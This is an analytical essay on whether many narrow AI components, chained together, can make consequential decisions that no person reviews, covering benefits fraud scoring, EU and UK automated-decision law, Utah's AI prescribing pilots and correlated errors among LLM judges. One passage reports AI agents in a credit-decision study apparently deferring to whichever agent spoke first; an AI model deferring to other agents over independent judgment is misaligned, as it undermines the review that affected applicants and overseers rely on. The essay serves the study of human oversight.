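# Can many narrow AI components add up to unreviewed autonomous behavior?

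## The claim that narrow components are safe

Machine learning produces software that learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Much of this software does one small job inside a larger system. For example, a model marks the pedestrians in a camera image or scores an application for fraud risk, and then other software or a person acts on the result. A common safety argument is that machine learning is harmless as long as it is confined to jobs like these and people decide the rest. It is an open question whether that still holds when many such models work together, each passing its results to the next.

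### Where people make the claim

Engineers make this claim about control systems. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, describes a learned controller that keeps the liquid in a tank at the right level, a task in the chemical industry for which a conventional controller was inadequate. Before such a controller was used in a nuclear power plant, Bye would want it "confined with a limited input and output", because engineers can then test it for its intended use and may come to trust it. Bye also wants a separate safety system that shuts the plant down if the controller fails. The claim that the plant is safe may then rest on that older equipment rather than on the AI. Bye also sketches an AI that filters alarms for operators when a disturbance sets off too many at once. It would provide additional advice, and the operators would still do their own analysis.

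Some people who think about much more powerful AI make a similar argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed many bounded AI services instead of one all-purpose agent. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft's AI division, favors systems for particular fields such as medical diagnosis. He argues that they pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges", meaning that it should be easier to make them pursue what people want and to keep them within limits.

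Public administrators base the claim on human involvement in decisions. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lets new claimants of Universal Credit, a state benefit, ask for an advance on their first payment. A machine-learning classifier scores these requests for fraud risk. An employee looks at the relevant information for each high-risk request and approves or declines it, so "there is always a human intervention and decision", according to the DWP's official description from December 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. In the United States, the Medicare agency CMS began a trial in six states in January 2026, in which technology companies check requests for certain treatments against Medicare's coverage rules. CMS promises in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation to refuse.

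Both agencies guarantee that a person is involved in refusals, which hurt the applicant, but not in approvals. The DWP approves some advances automatically, and CMS wants requests to be approved automatically wherever possible.

Officials accept AI in support functions around nuclear weapons but keep the decision to launch for people. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act has an exemption for some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task.

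### Components, interfaces and chains

A component is a part of a system with its own inputs, outputs and job. Here it is usually a trained model or a piece of ordinary software. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the typical design of a self-driving car. Eight vision components each handle a particular sensor or detection task. Their outputs go to modules that merge them and work out where the car is. Planning components then choose a trajectory, and a control module carries it out. The vision components are learned models. The planning and control modules may also be learned, or engineers may build them by older methods, so a developer can confine machine learning to perception.

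An interface is where a component's output passes to another component or to a person. It includes the assumptions that the designers or users on each side make about that output. Suppose a vision component reports a cyclist twelve meters ahead. The planner's designers assumed that the distance is measured from the front bumper and is up to date. The vision component's designers assumed something about how the planner would use the figure. Some of these assumptions are in a specification, and some are only in people's heads.

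A chain is a series of components in which the output of each becomes the input of the next, ending in an effect in the world. In the car, the brakes close. In the DWP's case, money arrives or doesn't, and one of the components is a human being.

### Three senses of "narrow"

People who call a component narrow can mean three things.

A component may be narrow in task, meaning that people ask it to do only a limited job. For example, a language model that sorts each letter from the public into one of five categories has a narrow task.

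A component may be narrow in ability, meaning that it could do only a few things even if someone asked for more. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, could do nothing else.

A component may also be narrow in authority, meaning that its output is allowed to trigger only limited actions. A programming assistant that can rewrite a whole code base but needs an engineer's approval for every change is narrow in authority but in few other ways.

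A system can easily have one of these limits without the others. The letter-sorting model is probably a general one that could also write a poem or a computer program. The National Academies explain that developers train one large "foundation" model on text and images from across the internet, then adapt it into many task-specific systems. Drexler gives the related example of translation, a bounded task that a system does better the more it knows about the world. A system with narrow abilities can also be autonomous. *Keep the Future Human* counts an auction bidding bot among the least worrying kinds of AI because it is neither general nor very capable, but the bot places its bids without human approval.

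Research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, distinguishes how capable an agent is from how much autonomy it is given. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent stop at regular intervals for a user's feedback, and can let a weak one run alone on simple, well-defined work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses two scales, one for what an agent is technically able to do and one for how much autonomy an organization allows it. An agent's place on the first scale informs its place on the second but does not determine it.

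People tend to conflate capability with autonomy, though. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of an agent's autonomy still rely on tests of its capability. The scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) also mixes the two, because its lower levels count tasks while its top level is about who is in control. It starts with systems that can act only as their principal dictates, moves up through "a single automated task" and "a range of automated tasks", and ends at full autonomy, where the principal has lost control.

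The intended sense of "narrow" matters because each kind of limit depends on something different. A limit on ability is part of the component and stays with it wherever it is used. A limit on task lasts as long as the people using the component keep to the task. A limit on authority depends on what someone has connected to the component's output, so nobody can find it by examining the component alone.

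### The argument in four premises

None of the people quoted above sets out the whole argument. Put together from its parts, it runs like this:

1. Each component's job is bounded, so its effects are known.
2. A component that only classifies, scores or drafts decides nothing.
3. If every component is safe in its job, the assembly is safe.
4. A person stands between output and consequence.

Therefore nothing of consequence happens unreviewed.

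The conclusion follows almost entirely from two premises. If components decide nothing, and a person reviews every output before it has consequences, then people make all the decisions that matter. If the claims about bounded jobs and safe assemblies are also true, that person will see the kind of output the designers expected, from a system that behaves without surprises.

In practice, supporters rely mainly on one half of the claim or the other. Nobody approves a tank controller's individual adjustments, so Bye's case for it rests on confinement, testing and the backup system. The DWP's case rests mainly on the employee who makes the decision, and the department supports it with some careful design. The employee does not see a risk rating or learn that a model made the referral. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so the arrival of a case is not in itself a sign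 of fraud.

### Why bounded parts appeal to engineers

Testers know what to measure when a component has a bounded job. Bye starts from the three questions that the US nuclear regulator uses to define risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For the tank controller, engineers answer the first two through confinement and testing, and address the third with backup safety systems. They can also validate, up to a point, that a conventional learned model gives the same output for the same input, which lets them treat it much like other software.

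The procedure for cars is more elaborate. Engineers start with a level of risk that society will tolerate for the whole vehicle and try to allocate a share to each subsystem and component. An ordinary component then gets a written specification, while a learned one has a set of training examples instead. As the National Academies describe it, the designers of a learned component choose an accuracy target and plot accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how much they will need. They do this for each driving situation in a catalog, such as a turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway. A separate team then gathers its own data and checks the component in each situation. This procedure depends on engineers being able to say what conditions the component will meet. That is much harder for a foundation model, which can produce content on an almost endless range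 of topics, and this is a fair reason to prefer a narrow component.

Performance can be simple to measure when a model has only one task, as with the DWP's classifier. Employees decide the requests it flags and a random sample of others. The DWP compared the two sets of outcomes for 2024/25 and found the model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The department had plenty of cases to draw on, since it paid 1.4 million advances to new claimants that year, worth £0.8 billion. It would be hard to get such a clear figure for a system whose job was to "administer benefits".

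Bounded parts are also easier to replace. Parnas's classic paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two ways of dividing the same small program, which makes an alphabetical index from lines of text. The conventional division made each processing step a module, so programmers who changed how the program stored its lines in memory had to change every module. In the other division, each module hid one design decision from the others, so the same change affected only one module. The finished programs might be identical when they ran, but the two divisions differed in how much people had to know about one part to work on another.

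A benefits department gets the same advantage when it retrains a fraud classifier without changing the payment software. The DWP can retrain its model without rebuilding Universal Credit, and does so if performance drops significantly or if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups.

The last advantage of a modular system is that people can understand it. Parnas hoped that programmers could study it one module at a time, and he quotes a 1970 textbook by Gauthier and Pont which says that they can trace errors to particular modules and so search less. This may matter even more for learned models than it did for the software of 1972. Engineers have great difficulty working out what happens inside a large neural network, but they can always record its inputs and outputs. With a chain of small models, they can do this at every interface, instead of only at the two ends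 of one large model that does the whole job.

### An invented example: the benefits office

The following office does not exist. It pays income support to 200,000 households and has four tools.

The first is a general language model that extracts the claimant's name, employer and pay from payslips and bank statements. Ordinary matching software then compares the pay figures with the income records that employers file with the tax authority. If the two disagree, a small classifier scores the discrepancy from 0 to 100, based on how closely it resembles past overpayments. If the score is above 70, a letter-writing tool fills in a template and sends it. The letter asks the claimant to explain the difference within 21 days and warns that payment will stop if they don't reply.

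Caseworkers read every answer and can decide either way. The office director set the threshold at 70 and approved the letter's wording when the system started.

The parts are fairly ordinary. The legal magazine Counsel reports that the DWP uses data-matching systems alongside its risk scoring. The letter with its deadline is invented, and the DWP's own model differs in that an employee decides each request it flags.

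The office appears to satisfy the argument. Each tool has a bounded job, and the staff tested each one before use. One extracts, one compares, one scores, and one drafts and posts a letter. None has the job of deciding whether anybody is entitled to money. Caseworkers have the power to correct mistakes.

For example, a claimant declares earnings of $1,900 a month, but the tax authority's records show $2,350. The classifier gives the discrepancy a score of 81, and a letter goes out the same night. The office receives no reply. The payment stops on the twenty-second day, before any caseworker has opened the file. Which of these steps was a decision, and who made it?

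## What it takes for a decision to have been reviewed

According to premise 2, a component that only classifies, scores or drafts decides nothing. Yet the claimant in the benefits office lost a payment before anyone had opened the file. The difficulty is partly that "decide" has two meanings. Deciding can be a job someone holds, in which case only the caseworkers decide. A decision can also be the point at which an outcome that could have gone either way becomes fixed for a particular person, and in that sense stopping the payment was a decision.

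Premise 2 can therefore be true of a classifier on its own and false of the same classifier in a chain. A score determines nothing if nobody uses it, but it can determine whether someone pays the rent if it triggers a letter that starts a 21-day clock. The safety argument still holds if people review the chain's decisions, so it depends heavily on what counts as review.

### The conditions for review

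A decision has been reviewed if a person examined it before it took effect and had the information, time and power to change it.

A reviewer first needs the relevant information, because they can't correct a mistake that depends on facts the screen leaves out. Suppose the $450 gap between the claimant's figure and the tax record is a travel allowance, which the office's rules don't count as earnings. A caseworker might discover this from the payslip, but can't if the screen shows only "score 81, send letter?" The caseworker also needs to know what the letter will do. If they think it requests information when it actually ends a benefit, they haven't reviewed the decision to end the benefit.

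Reviewers also need time and competence. A caseworker who has to clear 300 letters in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, which is enough to compare two numbers but not to read a year of bank statements. The same caseworker may know the benefit rules thoroughly but not know that the language model sometimes mistakes a year-to-date total for a month's pay.

A reviewer who has permission to reject a decision may still lack the power to do so in practice. If approving a letter takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, most letters will go out. Blame can have the same effect, because employees who wrongly override a machine may have to answer for it personally, while those who go along with it can blame the machine.

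For a decision to count as reviewed, the reviewer must act before it takes effect. A caseworker who reads an appeal in the fifth week can restore the payment and send the arrears, but by then the claimant may have missed the rent. Correcting a decision afterward is still valuable, and it is more useful where the harm is easy to undo.

Finally, the reviewer would sometimes have changed the decision if it had been wrong. An employee who approves everything fails this condition, even with the full file, plenty of time and complete authority. The standard is only "sometimes" because no reviewer catches every mistake. No single file can show whether a reviewer meets it, since it depends on what would have happened in a different case. A manager can test for it by slipping files with known errors into the queue. Counting reversals is less reliable. If the tools are right in 995 cases out of 1,000,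 a perfect reviewer changes only five, and a reviewer who changes none may be careless or may have received a batch without errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, is common enough that an office should test for it.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and lawyers have worked on a closely related idea, "meaningful human control", in the debate over autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that weapons should stay under such control, but not on what it was. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it, which are intended for civilian systems as well.

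They call one of them tracking, which requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many models and devices stand between a person and the final effect. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. An image classifier that separated wolves from huskies shows how a system can fail at this. It labeled its test pictures correctly, but it relied on the background. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

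The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. Drunk drivers are in no state to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, operators who could not have prevented an accident may still be responsible for not checking the system beforehand, or the responsibility may lie with designers who did not understand what they had built.

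Requiring that a reviewer would sometimes catch an error amounts to applying the tracking condition to the reviewer. In other respects, review is a more demanding standard than meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a system to track its operator's reasons. The reasons of designers, programmers or legislators may be enough. A benefits office with a sound policy and a director who answers for it could therefore be under meaningful human control even if nobody looked at most of the individual cases. Control also doesn't guarantee good results, since a system can track the reasons of people with bad aims.

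Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, come closer to a caseworker's situation because they extend meaningful human control to decision-support systems, which only give advice that a person is free to accept, revise or reject. In their view, the person must be able to assess whether the system has perceived the facts correctly, form a well-informed judgment about its recommendation, estimate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out errors. Where time pressure or career incentives prevent this, they call the result a "procedural façade of control", even if a person signs off on every action. Their condition covers information, time and power, but it falls slightly short of review as defined here, because people can be able to judge a recommendation and still never do it.

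### Files that a filter leaves out

A filter screens 100,000 files and passes 1% of them to staff, who examine those 1,000 files carefully. The filter settled the other 99,000 by excluding them, and nobody reviewed those exclusions. If one in 200 of them is wrong, there are 495 mistakes among the unread files, and the staff could do perfect work for years without seeing one.

How much this matters depends on what happens to an unflagged file. In a fraud check like the DWP's, an unflagged claimant gets the money, and a mistake costs the taxpayer. In a hiring filter that passes on the most promising 1%, unflagged applicants are rejected, so a mistake harms them. The employer could truthfully say that a person made every hiring decision, even though software had turned down 99% of the applicants.

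Files that the staff don't read are unreviewed, even when there is a good argument for using a filter to choose which ones they read. Defenders of filters point out that nobody was ever going to read 100,000 files. Before the filter, the staff would have read 1,000 files picked at random or taken from the top of the pile, so the filter removes no review and directs the same effort at better targets.

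If staff examine a random sample of 300 unflagged files and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Among 99,000 files, that still allows for nearly 990 errors. Staff can use what they learn about the filter to adjust or scrap it, but they learn nothing about the particular people in the files they did not draw.

### Silence that counts as an answer

In the benefits office, a caseworker reads the file only if the claimant writes back. People who are in the hospital or can't read the letter don't write back, so no caseworker reviews their cases, though these may well be the cases that most needed review.

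On the definition given above, nobody reviewed the stopped payment. Review has to be done by a person with power over the decision, and the office's caseworkers had that power but never used it. An opportunity to object protects the claimant, but it isn't review. The office did have some grounds for acting without a reply. Courts give judgment against defendants who fail to respond, and an agency can't wait forever for an answer. Silence may also be evidence, since a claimant with a good explanation has every reason to send it.

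The same problem arises when staff are the ones who stay silent. Suppose a system carries out its recommendation after 24 hours unless an employee objects. An employee who reads the file and deliberately doesn't object has reviewed the decision, but one who was on vacation has not. The logs are identical in both cases unless the system records who opened the file.

### Approved steps and an unseen combination

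In a more careful version of the office, one employee checks that the language model read the payslip correctly, another confirms that the tax authority's figure is higher, and a third makes sure that the letter quotes both numbers. All three are correct, but the claimant moved two weeks ago and the letter goes to the old address. Nobody considered whether this claimant should lose this payment, even though people checked every step.

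Separately approved steps add up to a reviewed outcome if someone has also examined how they combine, either in the individual case or in the design of the process. Requiring one person to check every step would face a serious objection, since large organizations can hardly work without dividing up approval. No single engineer checks every part of an airliner, but the manufacturer has people whose job is to examine how the parts fit together. In this office, it would have been enough for one person to look at the whole file, including the change of address, before the payment stopped.

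### A rule that someone approved years ago

A thermostat is a hard case for a strict definition of review. A householder sets it to 20 degrees and goes to bed, and the heating comes on at three in the morning. Nobody examined that decision before it took effect, but it would be odd to complain, because the householder examined the rule and the rule left nothing else to decide. By the same reasoning, the director who approved the threshold of 70 might claim to have reviewed every letter in advance.

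Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account partly supports the director, since it lets the reasons of people far upstream count. They also describe someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person can't blame the coin, because they knowingly relied on a random method, and the director is likewise responsible for what the threshold does. But someone can be responsible for an outcome that nobody examined, as the person who tossed the coin is.

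Approving a rule amounts to reviewing a case if the person who approved it could have said in advance what the rule would do in that case, and if nothing about the case would have changed their mind. Setting a thermostat easily meets this standard. So might passing a law that denies a benefit to anyone with savings above a certain sum, because legislators can see exactly what it does to a person with twice that amount and can argue about whether it is fair. Approving the threshold of 70 does not, because the director could not have said which claimants would score above it. At best, the director knew what share of them would, and how often people with such scores had been overpaid. Retraining the classifier can make this worse by changing who scores 70 while the threshold stays the same. Mistakes are also easier to miss, because the director may never hear from the people whose payments stopped,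 whereas a householder who sets the thermostat too low wakes up cold and turns it up.

Knowing the rates can be enough to review a policy, and for many purposes the policy is the right thing to review. Regulators approve vaccines for millions of people based on how often the vaccines help and harm, without examining the patients. But the DWP and CMS make a different promise about refusals, which is that a person considers each one.

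### Where European law draws the line

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting "without any human intervention", so the drafters had systems like hiring filters in mind.

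The word "solely" seems to offer companies two easy defenses. A company that computes a score can say that its customer makes the decision, and the customer can say that an employee was involved. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) dealt with the first. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions, which is an example of premise 2.

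The data protection authority in the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the European court whether producing the score was already an automated decision. The European judges considered the three elements of Article 22. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The processing was automated, since nobody disputed that SCHUFA engages in profiling. To assess the score's effect, they relied on the German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. The score therefore played "a determining role", and calculating it was itself a decision.

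They also pointed out that if the score were merely preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She couldn't get one from the bank either, because banks generally don't know how the agency arrives at its scores. Dividing the work between two companies would have left her without a right she would have had if one company had done the whole job.

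The ruling applies where the third party "draws strongly" on the score, so a component's legal status depends on what other people do with its output. To find out whether it was making decisions, SCHUFA would have had to study the banks rather than its own model. A commentator in Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, finds it less clear that a score is a decision than that the other elements are met, and notes how much the judges relied on the German court's description of lending practice. Banks may refuse nearly everyone with a low score because their employees defer to it, or because the employees look at each application and agree. Only deference is a failure of review, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show which is happening.

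The judgment sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court without outlawing credit scoring. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* says that court had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for it. The European judges had repeated the German court's serious doubts about the only national provision that might have authorized the practice.

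In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that such customers are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, an authority or a court must see it and weigh the competing interests. The ruling gives the affected person some of the information a reviewer would need, but only after the decision.

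### The British test

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU and then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement do or don't count as meaningful.

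This definition deals with the second half of the defense, the token employee, more directly than the European text does. An employee who clicks "approve" on every score is involved, but it would be hard to call that involvement meaningful. But Parliament left the employee's time, competence and authority out of the definition, so much depends on how regulators and courts interpret it. The DWP's practice of hiding the risk rating from its employees probably helps, because they can't simply copy a score they never see.

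The Act now lets organizations make significant decisions by purely automated means in most circumstances, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. British law thus relies more on correcting decisions after they are made, which works for people who notice a wrong decision and have the energy to contest it.

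### Review in stages: acne prescriptions in Utah

In a Utah pilot, a regulator has deliberately reduced review. Since October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been issuing first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state. It chooses among preapproved creams and gels using facial photographs and clinical data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for the company for twelve months and limits it to the services in its proposal.

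The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages:

| Stage | What physicians examine | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every prescription, by two independent physicians | Before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Prescriptions already issued | Weekly, afterwards |
| 3 | At least 10% of prescriptions, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement | Monthly for the sample, immediately for the reports |

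To leave the first stage, a company must show that physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and that the system never missed a "hard stop", a condition that rules a patient out. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, in which one physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients, prescriptions in the next stage of 500 are reviewed daily after they take effect, and a sample is reviewed weekly after that. The schedule affects how long a mistake can go unnoticed. In both accounts, a physician acts before the prescription takes effect only in the first stage.

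In the first stage, the prescriptions are reviewed decisions if the physicians take enough time and would catch errors. In the second, physicians correct prescriptions after they are issued. Acne treatment usually takes weeks, so a physician who spots a poor choice after a few days can still change most of the course. By the third stage, physicians are mainly auditing the system. If it issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, physicians may never see as many as 900 of them. If 20 of the 1,000 are wrong, a 10% random sample will contain two of those on average and has about a 12% chance of containing none.

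This may be sensible for acne creams. The AI can't prescribe oral drugs, and it has to turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. Physicians also disagree with one another, so 95% agreement doesn't mean that one prescription in 20 is a mistake. In an older Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Early results show clinicians agreeing with the AI as often as with one another, according to slides from the State of Utah.

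A licensed physician's name goes on every prescription at every stage. For refills, the state says physicians approve each one "either directly or through the protocol" they have set for the AI. This satisfies the tracing condition, since there is always somebody to hold responsible. Whether it is also review depends on how much the protocol resembles a thermostat. Some of it does, because a physician knows exactly what will happen to a 17-year-old, or to a patient whose acne scores above 3.5 on the standard severity scale. But the physician can't know in advance how severe the system will judge the acne in a particular photograph to be.

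The refill pilot also raised the question of how well evidence from reviewed cases applies to unreviewed ones. Doctronic could originally move toward automatic refills after 250 prescriptions in total, so a drug that hardly appeared among those 250 could have been refilled automatically along with the rest. The state now requires 250 within each group of medications. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the recommendation. The pilot continued, and the board set up a working group that now meets regularly with the AI office.

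Utah can also tighten review again. If a severe adverse event occurs in the acne pilot, the company must report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians check every prescription. That trigger will catch a dangerous reaction, but it will miss a wrong prescription if the patient gives up on the cream and tells nobody.

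## When safe parts make a safe whole, and when they do not

Premise 3 of the argument is that if every component is safe in its job, the assembly is safe. This is true only if safety is compositional. A property is compositional if the whole is sure to have it whenever each part has it. Being free of lead is compositional, because a car contains no lead if none of its parts do. Fitting through a door is not compositional, because every part of a wardrobe can fit through a door that is too small for the assembled wardrobe.

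### Emergent behavior

Emergent behavior is behavior of a whole system that arises from how its parts interact and that no part shows alone. A phantom traffic jam is an example. On a busy road with no accident or roadworks, one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and some way back the cars come to a standstill. An engineer who tested each car separately on a track would find no sign of the jam.

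Some philosophers use "emergence" in a stronger sense, for behavior of the whole that nobody could work out from its parts even in principle. Premise 3 can fail without this kind of emergence. In weak emergence, someone with a full description of the parts and their connections could deduce what the whole will do, but often only by running or simulating it. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist Rushby suspects that talk of emergence in engineering is "more glitter than substance". He thinks weak emergence reflects what people don't yet know, and that a behavior stops being emergent once a theory predicts it.

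Even so, a tester who looks only at components may be unable to describe the harm they need to test for. In an example Rushby takes from the researchers Black and Koopman, the main safety goal of a self-driving car is to avoid collisions, but "collision" means nothing for the brakes or the steering on their own. A tester can measure how fast the brakes respond, but has to argue separately that this is fast enough to avoid them. In the benefits office, nobody can test the payslip reader for wrongly stopping payments, because it doesn't stop payments.

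### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires. Engineers can compute the reliability of a chain from the reliability of its parts, as long as the parts fail independently. If a chain has twenty steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and any error spoils the result, the chain succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges this formula to calculate how long a task a language model can finish. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693, so a gain that barely shows on a single-step test makes the feasible task ten times as long.

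Engineers can also add error correction. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers supplied the strategy and used a separate call to a small language model for each move. For every move, their system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted.

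If the model is right with probability p, and the system waits for a lead of k votes, the winning answer is right with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a model that is right 99.9% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a billion. At that rate, a million-move task would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The actual system made every move correctly.

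This is strong evidence that a very long chain of very narrow steps can be reliable, but safety is a different property. If the strategy in the instructions had been harmful, the system would have used the same voting to carry it out just as accurately. A system can also be safe but unreliable, like a car that won't start.

The safety engineer Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, argues that a system can be unsafe even when every component is 100% reliable. In one incident she describes, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. The software would substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead. The pilot had followed his instructions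 and the software had worked as designed. Apparently nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution feature, and accidents often begin with mismatched assumptions like these.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to AI. A model's benchmark scores for accuracy, bias or "safety" describe a component. The paper considers good scores necessary for responsible design but not enough to show that the system around the model is safe.

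### When engineers can study parts separately

Engineers have good reasons to take systems apart anyway. To find the weight of a complicated machine, they can weigh the pieces and add up the results. Leveson gives four conditions under which this approach works:

- Each component operates independently.
- Each component behaves the same when examined alone as it does in the whole.
- There are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions.
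- Analysts can examine the interactions two components at a time and then combine the results.

Chains of AI models can break all four.

### Components that make the same mistakes

How much independence matters depends on how the components are arranged. It hardly matters in the twenty-step chain. Each step fails 1% of the time, so even if no two steps ever failed on the same case, the chain would still succeed 80% of the time. Shared errors help here, because failures that coincide spoil fewer cases.

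When one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes, it matters a great deal whether they fail independently. Suppose two checkers each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same errors, one in ten gets past both, and the second checker adds nothing.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine language models from seven model families make errors independently. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labeled. On 51 items, all nine models disagreed with the human majority. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

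Kohli converts such figures into an effective number of votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. By the same formula, adding more judges with equally correlated errors could not raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right.

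Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, comparing pairs of answers. Using better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues' voting worked because their model's mistakes were mostly random. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong in both runs. *LEAD* (2026) tested similar voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the errors were concentrated in a few hard steps. The model kept giving the same wrong answer on those steps, so more votes didn't help.

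### Components that behave differently in company

Test results for a single component apply to a chain only if the component behaves the same way there. Sinha and colleagues found that language models often didn't. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. If a model stayed 99% accurate on every turn, it would have an 86% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right, but even the best model in this experiment fell below 50%.

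The researchers suspected that the models' own earlier mistakes were part of the cause, so they planted false totals in the record of previous turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. A component's error rate therefore depended on how accurate the earlier steps were, and testing each step alone couldn't have revealed this. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, so the problem may now be largely solved.

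Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, found another way that an AI agent's behavior depends on the agents it works with. They invented 5,760 credit applications and had four agents, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, take turns considering each one. The last agent made the decision. They kept the agents and their instructions the same and tried all 24 possible orders.

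With a small model, the share of applications approved ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the order in which the agents went. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it still varied by at least 14 percentage points. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager went first. In another arrangement, the agents judged each application separately and another agent combined their views. This removed the effect of order, but the small model then approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. The larger model still distinguished between applicants.

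The cases were artificial, and the models were from 2024. The paper also reports that the larger agents agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time, and interprets this as a sign of deference to whichever agent went first. But all four agents ran on the same model, so they might have agreed anyway. The effect of who went first is better evidence of deference, because if the agents had ignored one another, only the role of the last agent, which made the decision, would have mattered.

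### Feedback and the $23 million book

In a feedback loop, a component's output comes back to it as input. The benefits office could easily create one by retraining its classifier every year and counting each stopped payment as a confirmed overpayment. People who don't answer letters, perhaps because they move often, would then appear in the training data as overpaid. The new classifier would give similar people higher scores, so they would receive more letters and more of their payments would stop. Someone who tested the classifier against the office's own records would find that it was performing well.

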